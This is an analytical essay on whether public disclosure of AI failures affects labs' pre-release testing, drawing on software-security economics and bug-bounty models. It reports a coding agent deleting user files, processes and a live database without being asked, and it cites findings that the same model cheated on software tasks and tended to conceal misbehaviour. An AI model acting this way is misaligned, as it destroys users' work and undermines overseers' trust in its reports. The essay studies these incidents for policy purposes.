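# Does Public Disclosure of AI Model Failures Strengthen or Weaken Labs' Own Safety Testing?

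## Who finds an AI model's failures, and what does it mean to disclose one?

Disclosure of an AI failure means telling people outside the company that built a model that the model behaves in a harmful or unintended way. The companies that train the largest general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called labs. They test their models before release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation, but they miss some failures. Outside researchers, paid bug hunters and ordinary users find some of these, and some of their findings become public. The software industry has had a similar arrangement for about three decades. A lab that expects outsiders to expose its failures may test harder before release to avoid embarrassment, or it may test less because other people will look for the failures.

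Much depends on who the outsiders are and what they may say.

| Who finds the failure | Who pays for the search | Who learns of it first | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own testers | The lab | Lab staff | The lab |
| Contracted outside testers | Usually the lab; some testers decline payment | The testers and the lab | The lab, through a review clause |
| Bounty hunters | The hunter, until the lab rewards a valid report | The hunter, then the lab | Largely the lab, through the bounty's rules |
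| Independent researchers | Their employers, their funders or themselves | The researchers | The researchers |
| Users | The users, sometimes in lost work | The user, then anyone who reads the post | The user |

### One failure, from the lab to the public

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that can work as a coding agent, running commands on a computer instead of only suggesting them. Before the release, staff replayed coding sessions from inside the company. They cut each session off partway, let either Sol or its predecessor GPT-5.5 continue it in a simulated environment, and had an automated monitor grade the final turn for misconduct from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published report on the model's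 tests and their results, Sol committed grade-3 acts more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one case from actual use inside the company, an employee had approved the removal of three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, picked three others without asking, killed their running processes and deleted workspaces that may have held unsaved work.

OpenAI paid for this search, and its staff saw the results first. The company published them on 9 July and advised users to supervise the model during long coding runs.

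Contracted testers had examined the same model. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had access to the final version, a second version OpenAI called "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) detected more cheating on its software tasks than it had with any other public model in the same test set-up. It also concluded, from its own observations and incidents OpenAI shared, that Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour. METR's report does not mention deleted files. Its testers had concentrated on the model's capabilities rather than its conduct.

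METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to this review, which it understood as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to rely on the exercise as formal oversight. Such terms are normal for OpenAI, whose *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require written approval before a tester publishes. OpenAI offers to pay all these testers regardless of the result, and notes that some decline.

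After a model is released, outsiders can report its failures through bug bounties, which are a company's standing offers to pay for reports of valid flaws. The older kind covers ordinary software defects, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI had rewarded 409 of these between April 2023 and March 2026. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty, which covers harmful actions by its agents if the report shows plausible and material harm. A developer whose files had disappeared could have tried to report the loss there. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, but OpenAI handles some of them in private programmes. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000. Participants in that scheme apply for a place and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

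Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its bounty policy of May 2026. The programme covers infrastructure and code. Anthropic asks people who find jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations to email it instead, although it also runs a bounty for weaknesses in its classifiers, the automatic filters around its models. In the policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it has confirmed in writing that they may. Only the first person to report a vulnerability gets paid.

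In Sol's case, users made the damage public. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) collected three complaints. Joey Kudish, a developer, wrote on X that the model finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't requested and deleted files from his home directory. He had backups. Bruno Lemos reported that it emptied the tables of a live database. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, had given the agent full access to his Mac and lost almost all his files. Nobody has confirmed that one flaw caused all three incidents. The entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), is dated 12 July, three days after the system card.

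So OpenAI had described the tendency in print before these users encountered it. The users proved that it could wreck an outside user's computer, and they told everyone at once.

### What the words mean

Most of the vocabulary comes from software security and doesn't fit AI exactly. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI failures, uses *flaw* as the broadest term. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Sol's readiness to delete things that nobody had named is an example. An *incident* is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy, such as the emptying of Shumer's disk.

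A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. The three deletions involved no attacker, so the word does not fit them, but it would if somebody could trigger the same behaviour on purpose, for instance by hiding an instruction in a web page that the agent reads. The distinction affects payment, because bounties began as rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's policy includes a borderline case. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user responsible for switching the mode on and does not accept the result as a vulnerability.

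*Full disclosure* means publishing a flaw immediately, without waiting for a fix. The posts on X were full disclosure. In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the developer privately first, and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Labs are sometimes the finders. Anthropic (2026) uses Claude to look for vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, tells the maintainers privately, and gives them time to issue a patch before the details become public. A *patch* is a change made after release to remove or suppress a flaw.

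Two terms from economics describe how disclosure might backfire. *Moral hazard* is taking less care because someone else bears part of the resulting harm. When an agent wipes a customer's database, the customer loses the data, and the lab may lose little more than some goodwill. *Crowding out*, as it applies here, is a fall in *in-house effort* (the staff, time and money a developer spends looking for flaws itself) because outside testing is available. The two can occur separately. For example, a lab that bears all the losses from its failures might still cut its testing team because bounty hunters find the same flaws more cheaply, which would be crowding out without moral hazard.

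### Faster repair is not the same as more testing

People who say that disclosure "works" can mean that labs repair known flaws faster, or that labs do more testing before release. One can improve while the other declines, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lab builds a model with 50 flaws. Its testers find and remove 40 before release, outsiders find the other 10 afterwards, and the lab takes 30 days to repair each one. For the next model, which also has 50 flaws, the lab moves half its testers to a rapid-response team. The remaining testers catch 20 flaws and 30 reach the public, but each repair takes only 10 days.

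The lab now repairs flaws three times as fast, but its testing before release has got worse, and three times as many flaws have reached users. The total number of days that reported flaws stayed open is unchanged at 300 (10 flaws × 30 days before, 30 flaws × 10 days now). That total also leaves out the time before anyone notices a flaw and the harm that leads to its discovery. These omissions may not matter much when a chatbot gives a rude answer, but when an agent deletes files, the first victim has lost them before anyone reports the flaw, and a patch doesn't restore them.

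The opposite combination is also possible. A lab that tests harder may remove all the easy flaws and ship only obscure ones, which take longer to repair. Evidence about repair speed is therefore weak evidence about testing effort, and vice versa. Outsiders can often estimate how long a repair took, but they can seldom see how many hours of testing came before a release.

### The case for outside testing

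The best-known argument for letting more outsiders in appeared in March 2025. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarised a paper that they had written with 32 others from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy, under the title *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They divide testers by their distance from the developer. First-party testers work for it, second-party testers work under contract to it, and third-party testers have no contract with it at all. (OpenAI uses "third party" for METR and its other contracted testers, whom this scheme would put in the second group.)

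They want the third group for its expertise, independence and scale. Longpre estimated in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk on the same work, that about a billion people use these systems, in tens of languages. A lab's test team probably lacks a fluent speaker of some of them. People use the models for many purposes, including as companions for children and to look for security holes. Lawyers and doctors will recognise bad answers in their own fields that a machine-learning engineer would accept. Outsiders also have no stake in the launch date, and there are far more of them than in-house testers, since any user or journalist can report what they see.

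Longpre and Appel add that a flaw in one model often exists in similar models from other labs, so a report that reaches only one company leaves the others exposed. They propose a standard report form, a central body to pass reports to every affected company, bounties that cover safety as well as security, and safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. Without that promise, a lab's ordinary terms of service, which may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, can deter researchers from looking for flaws at all.

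The argument is persuasive about coverage, but it rests on the size of the problem and doesn't measure how many flaws outsiders find that insiders would have missed. The Sol deletions fit the argument poorly, because the in-house team found the problem first. The coalition behind the paper also had its own interests, since its authors' employers included HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose business is running bounty programmes, as well as Google and Microsoft.

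Longpre treats outside testing as a complement to labs' own work. He praises the labs' internal teams and wants all the kinds of tester at once. This assumes that labs will not cut their own testing when outsiders arrive, in which case more outside testing can only help. If a lab responds by testing less, the paper's three reasons do not establish whether the coverage gained would exceed the coverage lost.

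### Why findings end up on social media

Outsiders can substitute for a lab's testers, or put pressure on them, only if their findings reach the lab or another organisation that takes reports. To study how well this works, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems for the FLARE-AI study: four run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three by bodies that coordinate security reports, and five by incident databases and similar organisations. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine employees of AI developers.

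Only 3 of the 12 systems let a reporter stay anonymous. Nine had some route to public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations, but the team saw little evidence that developers made reports public or shared them with competitors. The forms ranged from 7 fields, for OpenAI's bounty, to 53. Many of the flaw researchers the team spoke to did not know about the channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

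A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on models from four labs has to find each lab's form or address and check whether jailbreaks are in scope, which at several of the labs they are not. She then gives much the same information four times. Most of the labs ask for her name, which is a risk if her testing broke the terms of service. She may not be paid, and while she waits for permission to publish, someone else may announce the same jailbreak and take the credit. A post on X takes a few minutes, reaches all four labs at once and has a public date. Longpre writes that people in this position tend to keep quiet, email one company, or post on social media to avoid being scooped. Only the post reaches everyone affected, but it also reaches attackers.

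It can also bring a quick answer. After Shumer's complaint, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, contacted him and offered help.

It is uncertain how many people post AI failures on social media because the reporting forms are bad. Longpre and colleagues partly blame confusing reporting channels for the many jailbreaks posted publicly, but they do not count those jailbreaks, and their account of what researchers know rests on conversations with a selected group, mostly from North America and Europe. They inspected the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty. Some people would post publicly even if the forms were perfect. A man who has just lost his files, for example, may want to warn others or complain.

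The failures that the public hears about are a skewed sample, weighted towards those that users could see for themselves and those that researchers chose to post. Confidentiality terms keep much of what contracted testers and bounty hunters find from the public, and flaws that researchers keep to themselves go unrecorded. A rise in publicly reported failures could mean that a lab has tested less, or only that more people have started posting.

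## Does the threat of publication make software vendors repair flaws faster?

Economists have studied how software vendors respond when outsiders publish vulnerabilities in their products, and most of this work concerns the speed of repair. In the early 2000s, someone who found a vulnerability could post it to Bugtraq, a public mailing list, or report it to CERT/CC, a coordination centre that passes reports to vendors. CERT/CC typically allowed 45 days for a patch, according to Telang and Wattal's *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (2005), while an industry body, the Organization for Internet Safety, recommended 30. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. The right length for a deadline depends on how the vendor reacts to it.

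### Why a deadline can beat both secrecy and instant publication

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled how vendors react to the threat of publication in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. Their model starts after someone has found a vulnerability. A planner, representing a body such as CERT/CC that acts in the public interest, sets a protected period during which nobody publishes the flaw. The vendor then decides when to release a patch.

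The vendor weighs two costs. A quick patch is expensive, since it takes engineers away from other work, but customers lose money to attackers for as long as they wait. Licence agreements usually limit the vendor's liability for those losses, so it feels only part of them, through lost sales and a damaged reputation. Telang and Wattal write this share as λ (lambda):

- Vendor's cost = cost of the patch + λ × customers' losses
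- Society's cost = cost of the patch + customers' losses

When λ is less than 1, the vendor bears less than the full loss from each day of delay, so it tends to patch later than would be best for society, a case of moral hazard. The planner can choose the publication date, but it cannot order a patch or change λ. Publication tells more attackers about the flaw, which raises customers' losses and the part the vendor bears. A vendor that expects this has a reason to patch the flaw before publication.

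A hypothetical example shows the effect. Suppose that releasing a patch on day *t* costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by *t*, so a 60-day patch costs $60,000 and a 120-day patch costs $30,000. Until the patch arrives, customers lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $4,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses. If the flaw is kept secret permanently, the vendor minimises its own cost, 3,600,000/*t* + 250*t*, by patching on day 120. The total cost to society, 3,600,000/*t* + 1,000*t*, is lowest with a patch on day 60.

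| Publication date | Day of patch | Cost of patch | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 60 | $60,000 | $240,000 | $300,000 |
| Day 30 | 60 | $60,000 | $150,000 | $210,000 |
| Day 60 | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Day 90 | 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| Never | 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |

Instant publication halves the repair time compared with secrecy, but it has the highest total cost because attackers know about the flaw for all 60 days of the repair. A 30-day deadline doesn't bring the patch any sooner, because the vendor would rather miss the deadline than pay for a faster repair. With a 60-day deadline, the vendor finishes on the day of publication, so customers never face the higher rate of loss. Arora and colleagues likewise found that the patch and publication sometimes coincide under the best policy.

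The extremes make sense only under particular conditions. If λ were 1, the vendor in the example would choose day 60 without any threat, and publishing before the patch could only do harm. If publication hardly increased attacks, a deadline would have little effect on the vendor, but early publication would do little damage.

Arora and colleagues then let the vendor choose the patch's quality as well as its release date, assuming that quality affects how many customers install it. A longer protected period did not always produce a better patch. Quality costs money, and the vendor gets only its share of the benefit however much time it has, so it could spend the extra weeks on its next product instead.

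In another extension, some customers can protect themselves with a work-around, such as switching off the affected feature, but only if they know about the flaw. The planner therefore shortens the protected period. This exposes customers who cannot use the work-around sooner, and total losses can be higher than if no work-around existed.

In the model, the best deadline depends on the flaw. A single deadline, like Project Zero's 90 days, will be too long for a one-line fix and too short for a flaw in a chip's design, but vendors can't negotiate it. An extendable deadline would weaken the threat, because a vendor that expected more time would plan to use it. Even a good record of repairs within 90 days would not prove that the deadline caused them, because some vendors would have patched in time anyway. To measure the effect of publication, researchers need to compare flaws that became public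 before a patch with flaws that did not.

### How much faster vendors patched

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang made this comparison with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerability reports. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, to study how long vulnerabilities went unpatched. The method can include vulnerabilities that were still unpatched when the data ended. Leaving these out would remove the slowest repairs from the sample and make vendors look faster than they were.

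*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), a conference paper, found mainly that disclosure raised the hazard, the chance that a patch arrives today if it hasn't arrived already, by 137%. It also estimated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The final journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), put the rise in the instantaneous probability of a patch at "nearly two and a half times". An increase of 137% means 2.37 times the original chance, so the two versions almost certainly describe an effect of the same size.

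The 137% figure is the increase in the daily chance of a patch, not in the number of flaws eventually patched, and the 29 days is an average reduction in the wait. If the daily chance were constant at 2%, the average wait would be 50 days. Multiplying that chance by 2.37 would cut the wait to about 21 days, which is 29 days shorter. In practice the daily chance changes over time, so this is only a guide to what an effect of that size might look like.

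Open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source vendors, and vendors patched severe vulnerabilities sooner than minor ones. Vendors responded more slowly when CERT/CC had not handled the report. Arora and colleagues suggested that CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and gave them useful analysis of each flaw. If so, some of the apparent effect of pressure may depend on a competent intermediary, similar to the central body that Longpre and Appel want for AI flaws. For the journal version, Arora and colleagues repeated the test on a second public dataset and got consistent results.

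The main weakness of this evidence is that finders chose which flaws to publish. They may go public when a vendor ignores their emails, which would associate publication with slow vendors. Or they may publish minor flaws freely and report dangerous ones privately. Either habit would make publication look less effective than it is. It would look more effective than it is if finders published most readily when they knew the repair was easy.

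Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses data from 2001 to 2003 that the four researchers had released. In the raw data, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities stayed open longer than those that only the vendor knew about. The blogger argued that this was because the worst flaws tended to go through private channels and vendors dealt with them first. To allow for this, he fitted a Cox model, a standard regression for survival data, with terms for severity, year, open-source status and vendor size. He used 2,242 records, of which 2,081 ended in a patch. He concluded that patches took 35% longer after private disclosure, and a revised model raised the figure to 63%.

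That seems to support the original finding, but the printed results of the first model suggest the opposite. In a Cox model of the time to a patch, a positive coefficient means the patch comes sooner, and the coefficient for private disclosure is positive (1.64). The coefficients for open-source software and severity, which Arora and colleagues had found to speed up repair, are also positive. The blogger appears to have read the sign backwards, in which case his 35% would mean that a privately disclosed flaw was 35% *more* likely to get its patch on any given day.

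This average combines years with opposite results. For flaws of average severity, the coefficients imply that a privately disclosed flaw was about 2.8 times as likely as a public one to be patched on a given day in 2001, and 1.4 times as likely in 2002. In 2003 it was only 0.7 times as likely, so publication was associated with faster repair only in that year.

The reanalysis is too rough to overturn the published result. The blogger called the averaging "hand waving", and the first model had an R-squared of 0.148, which he described as very poor. The journal estimate deserves more weight, especially because a second dataset supported it. Publication probably did speed up repair, but the effect may have varied a good deal from year to year. A multiplier of 2.37 from the early 2000s is a poor basis for predicting what a vendor would do today, and a worse one for predicting what an AI lab would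 do.

### Pressure from other vendors and from investors

Vendors often share a flaw because they use the same component or copied the same design. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) examines how the time a vendor took to patch a shared flaw varied with the number of other vendors that had it, counting rivals in the same market separately from companies that sold something else. Both groups affected how quickly a vendor patched.

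A rival can push a vendor to repair a flaw faster, since customers can switch to whoever fixes it first. A company in another market can't take those customers, but its patch can reveal the flaw. Once a printer company repairs code that a router also uses, attackers can study the change and try the same attack on the router. For the router company, the printer patch amounts to publication of the flaw on a date it does not control. The same could happen to AI labs when one of them describes how it repaired a jailbreak that also works on the others' models.

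*The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), however, examined web browser security patches between 2009 and 2018 and found that higher market concentration could speed up patching, though less so when one vendor was too dominant. Browsers are free and earn money through advertising, so vendors compete on quality rather than price. Perhaps a vendor with a large share of users has more to lose from a flaw, until it becomes so large that users have no real alternative. In terms of the 2008 model, λ depends on the market as well as on the law.

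Share prices provide a rough measure of how much publicity hurts vendors. Telang and Wattal collected 146 vulnerability announcements about 18 listed companies, made between January 1999 and May 2004, from newspapers, news services and CERT. For each announcement, they estimated how the company's share price normally moved with the NASDAQ index, using 160 trading days that ended shortly before the announcement. They then compared the price change on the day of the announcement with the change that relationship predicted. For example, if the index rose by 1% and a share that usually matched it rose by only 0.37%, they would attribute a loss of 0.63% to the announcement.

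That was the average loss, and it came to about $0.86 billion per announcement because these were large companies. Shares did worse than expected after 64% of announcements, and the average loss was still 0.53% without the most extreme tenth of results at each end. Microsoft accounted for more than 40% of the sample, but the other companies' average loss was almost as large, at $0.81 billion.

The evidence that the loss lasted is weaker. Telang and Wattal estimated a loss of 0.65% over the day of the announcement and the next day combined, which was only weakly significant. They could not distinguish their estimates for longer periods from zero. These were 0.47% over three days, 0.25% over six days and 0.8% over eleven days. The loss could still have lasted, because ordinary price movements accumulate over longer periods and can hide a loss of this size. But a vendor's managers could reasonably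 have decided to ignore a drop in the share price that might be reversed by the end of the week.

Vendors' share prices fell more when a flaw exposed confidential information than when it merely disrupted a service. They also fell about 0.8 percentage points more when the vendor had no patch ready, and only 24% of the announcements came with one. A vendor that cares about its share price therefore has a reason to finish the patch before the flaw is announced. But it can also gain time for the patch by persuading the finder to wait, and Telang and Wattal thought the losses helped explain why vendors were pressing for limits on disclosure.

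Vendors had found 36% of the flaws themselves. Telang and Wattal expected investors to penalize a vendor less for these flaws, because finding them suggested that it took security seriously, but the loss in market value was no smaller than when an outsider had found the flaw. A vendor would have done better to find the flaw before release, or to repair it quietly, than to announce it after release.

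### Publication also helps attackers

The standard objection to publishing early is that attackers read the same announcements as customers. The 2008 model already includes this risk, which is why instant publication does so badly in the worked example. In practice, the risk depends on what the finder publishes. A warning to switch off a feature reveals much less than exploit code, a working program that carries out the attack.

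The evidence against publication is clearest for exploit code. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?*, the sixth in a series of studies with the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, estimated that attackers gained an average advantage of 47 days when exploit code came out before the patch. The seventh, Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, reported that exploitation moved an average of 98 days earlier in such cases. The two studies describe the attackers' gain differently, so their figures do not show that the problem doubled between reports. Both studies come from the same partnership, so they are not independent, and Kenna sells software for deciding which vulnerabilities to patch first.

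Kenna Security also acknowledged that publishing exploit code may have led to earlier detection of attacks rather than earlier attacks. Once the code is public, antivirus companies can write signatures that recognise it, and they may start to notice attacks that were already happening. Finders may also be more inclined to release code for flaws that attackers already want to use. Even so, the size of the shift is a good reason to withhold exploit code until a patch exists.

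Tenable found in *cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* that only 2.6% (about 1,660) of the 63,862 entries added to the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities between January 2024 and September 2025 had public proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack. For 56% of those, the code appeared in less than seven days, leaving defenders little time. Tenable, too, sells tools for managing vulnerabilities.

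Attackers have also become faster. *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (CSO Online, 2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7. Attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The median time between a vulnerability's publication and its appearance on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited fell from 8.5 days to 5. These figures do not isolate the effect of publishing *before* a patch, because they include flaws that were published together with a patch and flaws that attackers were using before anyone else knew about them.

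Publication is still risky when it waits for the patch. The discussion paper *Network Security* models a vendor that announces a vulnerability and issues an update at the same time. The update protects only the customers who install it, while the announcement helps hackers work out how to attack the rest. In the worked example above, losses stopped on the day of the patch. If some customers were slow to install it, losses would continue, and the total would be higher for every policy that involved publication. This problem is smaller for an AI model that runs on the lab's own servers, because the lab can install a repair for everyone.

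Faster attackers weaken the case for instant publication more than the case for a deadline. Suppose faster attacks raise customers' losses after publication in the example from $4,000 to $9,000 a day. With instant publication, the vendor now releases a patch on day 40, but the total cost rises from $300,000 to $450,000. With a 60-day deadline, the cost remains $120,000, because the vendor has even more reason to finish in time and the higher losses never occur. This holds only if the vendor can meet the deadline. If the repair needs 100 days, enforcing the deadline makes things worse, because customers lose $9,000 a day for the last 40 days.

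### Repair after discovery, not testing before release

All of this evidence concerns flaws that have already reached customers. In the 2008 model, the vulnerability exists from the first day, so the vendor has no decision to make about testing. The survival studies measure how long vendors then take to release a patch. Arora, Forman and colleagues use time to patch as their measure of "ex-post" quality, meaning quality after the product is on sale. None of these studies counts the testers a vendor employed or the flaws they removed before release. Other models address how a vendor might trade pre-release testing against bug bounties or an earlier release date.

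Advocates of full disclosure hoped that it would eventually force vendors to write more secure software. Telang and Wattal came closest to addressing whether it did, but they knew of no empirical evidence that it had. They found a penalty that could encourage more testing, but did not check whether any vendor tested more. They also cited an estimate that a security fix cost $2,000 to $9,000 during testing, and more than four to eight times as much once the product had shipped. That is a reason to test earlier even if outsiders publish nothing, but vendors had a reputation for selling first and fixing later because they wanted to reach the market before their competitors.

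## When would a company that expects outsiders to find flaws test less?

A company gains less from extra testing before release if it can repair flaws cheaply afterwards or expects friendly hackers to report them privately, and more if it expects newspapers to report them. Economists who have modelled these incentives for software vendors reach different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much a vendor loses when an outsider finds a flaw.

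### Cheap patches favour an earlier release

A vendor may cut its testing even if nobody outside is looking for flaws. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003; final version 2006) models a firm that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. Testing removes bugs but delays sales. Patches can replace some testing, and their cost is mostly fixed, since a finished patch costs little more to send to ten million customers than to ten thousand.

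Suppose a vendor can release a program now or test it for another three months. Releasing now would earn an extra $2 per customer, but the bugs would cost the vendor $0.50 per customer in refunds and complaints before a patch arrived. Writing the patch would cost $3 million. The vendor gains $1.50 per customer minus $3 million, so it releases now if it has more than 2 million customers. A toaster company with the same $2 gain and $0.50 cost, but which had to send every customer a $3 replacement part, would lose $1.50 per toaster by releasing early, however many it sold. Arora and colleagues draw this contrast with physical goods, where market size doesn't affect the choice of quality.

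They also found that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because a monopolist keeps its price high and sells fewer copies, so the cost of a patch is spread over fewer customers. In the example, a vendor that sells 1.5 million copies keeps testing, while a planner supplying all 3 million people who would benefit from the program would release it now.

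So a buggy release followed by a patch can be good for customers. They get to use the product three months earlier, and the patch then fixes the bug. The argument is much weaker when the bug does something that a patch can't undo, such as wiping a disk. The toaster comparison also leaves out that a large market, which lowers the cost of a patch per customer, makes the bug more attractive to attack. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2005), who modelled vendors' upfront investment in quality, point out that hackers have more incentive to look for weaknesses in a successful network.

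AI labs mostly run their models on their own servers, so they can deliver patches cheaply, which gives them a reason to test less. But *Patching the Cloud* (2015) notes that a vendor that hosts its own software also bears a larger share of the costs of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. That gives labs a reason to test more.

The 2003 version adds a result that connects repair speed with testing. Investment in patching and early release are complements, so a firm that invests more in its ability to patch can enter the market sooner. A publication deadline may lead a vendor to build a larger repair team, which makes it cheaper to ship bugs. But the deadline also makes shipping bugs more expensive, because each one may need a rushed repair. Which effect is larger depends on how much a rushed repair costs once the team exists.

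### A bounty brings the release date forward

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) adds hackers to a model of how a vendor chooses its release date. The vendor first chooses how long to test and how large a bounty to offer for a bug. Ethical hackers, who want the bounty and the reputation, and malicious hackers, who want to exploit the bug, then decide how hard to search. Only the first person to find a bug gains anything from it.

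The vendor releases its software at time *t*. K(*t*) is the chance that a severe bug is still there. It falls as testing continues, but each extra week reduces it by less than the week before. R(*t*) is the vendor's revenue, which also falls with delay, and each extra week costs more than the last. Let C be the average cost to the vendor of a severe bug that is present at release. Leaving out minor bugs, the vendor maximises:

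- Profit = R(*t*) − K(*t*) × C

Another week of testing is worthwhile if it saves more in expected bug costs than it loses in revenue. The vendor releases when the two are equal:

- −R′(*t*) = −K′(*t*) × C

R′ and K′ are the rates at which revenue and the chance of a bug change over time. Both are negative, so the minus signs turn them into a weekly loss of revenue and a weekly reduction in risk. A lower C makes the right-hand side smaller, so the vendor stops testing sooner.

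C depends on who finds the bug and what they do with it. If T is the damage from an attack and *p* is the bounty:

- C without a bounty = (chance that an attacker is first × T) + (chance that an ethical hacker is first × *x*T)
- C with a bounty = (chance that an attacker is first × T) + (chance that an ethical hacker is first × *p*)

Without a bug bounty, an ethical hacker may publish a bug without warning the vendor. Gal-Or and colleagues assume that this does harm, but less than an attack would. A bounty makes ethical hackers search harder, so attackers are less often the first to find the bug, and its rules require ethical hackers to coordinate publication with the vendor.

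For example, suppose the chance that a severe bug remains after *t* weeks of testing is K(*t*) = 1/*t*, or 10% after ten weeks, and the vendor loses revenue at a rate of $1,000 × *t* per week. The release condition becomes 1,000*t* = C/*t*², or *t*³ = C/1,000.

| Situation | Average cost of a remaining severe bug (C) | Weeks of testing | Chance that a severe bug remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | $512,000 | 8 | 12.5% |
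| No bounty | $1,000,000 | 10 | 10% |
| No bounty, costlier publicity | $1,728,000 | 12 | 8.3% |

These figures are invented, and they treat C as fixed. In the full model, C varies with K(*t*) because hackers search harder when they think there is more to find. Gal-Or and colleagues handle this by writing the profit with a bounty as the profit without one plus the gain from having it. That gain shrinks as testing goes on, because a bounty is worth most when the software is buggy. At the release date that would be best without a bounty, the profit without a bounty is at its peak, so releasing a little earlier barely reduces it but increases the gain from the bounty. The vendor can therefore increase its total profit by releasing earlier, and its customers get software with more bugs.

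The last row of the table comes from the same model, in which a vendor without a bounty tests for longer when uncoordinated publication would harm it more (a higher *x*). Vendors have used bounties to avoid this harm. Netscape, which made an early web browser, set one up in 1995 to control uncoordinated disclosure of its bugs, and some programmes forbid hackers to publish at all. In the model, then, a bounty brings release forward partly because the vendor controls publication and partly because of the extra searching. A bounty that left hackers free to publish would presumably bring the date forward by less.

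A bug bounty can reduce attacks even if the software is released with more bugs. If the chance that a bug remains at release rises from 10% to 12.5%, but the bounty cuts the chance that attackers find it first from 50% to 30%, the chance of an attack falls from 5% (10% × 50%) to 3.75% (12.5% × 30%). But bugs that cause damage without an attacker, as when a coding agent deletes the wrong files, become more common. Gal-Or and colleagues leave open whether society gains. Customers get new features sooner, but the software is less secure and they know less about the risks, because the vendor controls what becomes public.

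The rush to release is closer to crowding out than to the potential moral hazard they describe, since the vendor in the model still bears losses from attacks. The model also measures testing only by its duration, but a vendor that doubled its testing staff, or automated their work, could release earlier without testing less.

August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, found that more outside reporting can make a later release preferable. They modelled crash reports that users' computers send to the vendor automatically. The vendor in their model stops testing on the day of release and relies on users' reports from then on. It has to process every report, and each one costs more to process than a report from its own testers. It also receives duplicates until it has fixed the bug, and staff can take more than 20 minutes to recognise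 a duplicate. These costs give the vendor a reason to remove more bugs before release.

### A race to find one flaw

Zhou and Hui (2026), in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, modelled in-house effort directly instead of inferring it from the release date. A firm has one vulnerability in its system. It first decides whether to offer a bounty and how large to make it. The firm and the hackers then choose how hard to search, and each searcher's chance of finding the flaw first is:

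- Chance of being first = own effort ÷ (*d* + everyone's effort)

The number *d* represents how hard the search is, and including it means that nobody may find anything. If the firm or a friendly hacker finds the flaw first, the firm fixes it at once, but if an attacker does, the firm suffers the whole loss.

Hackers differ in how much they could earn by misusing the flaw. Some could earn so little that they wouldn't search for it without a bounty. Others would attack if there were no bounty, but will sell the flaw to the firm if the bounty is at least as much as they could earn from an attack. The rest attack anyway because they can earn more than the bounty by doing so.

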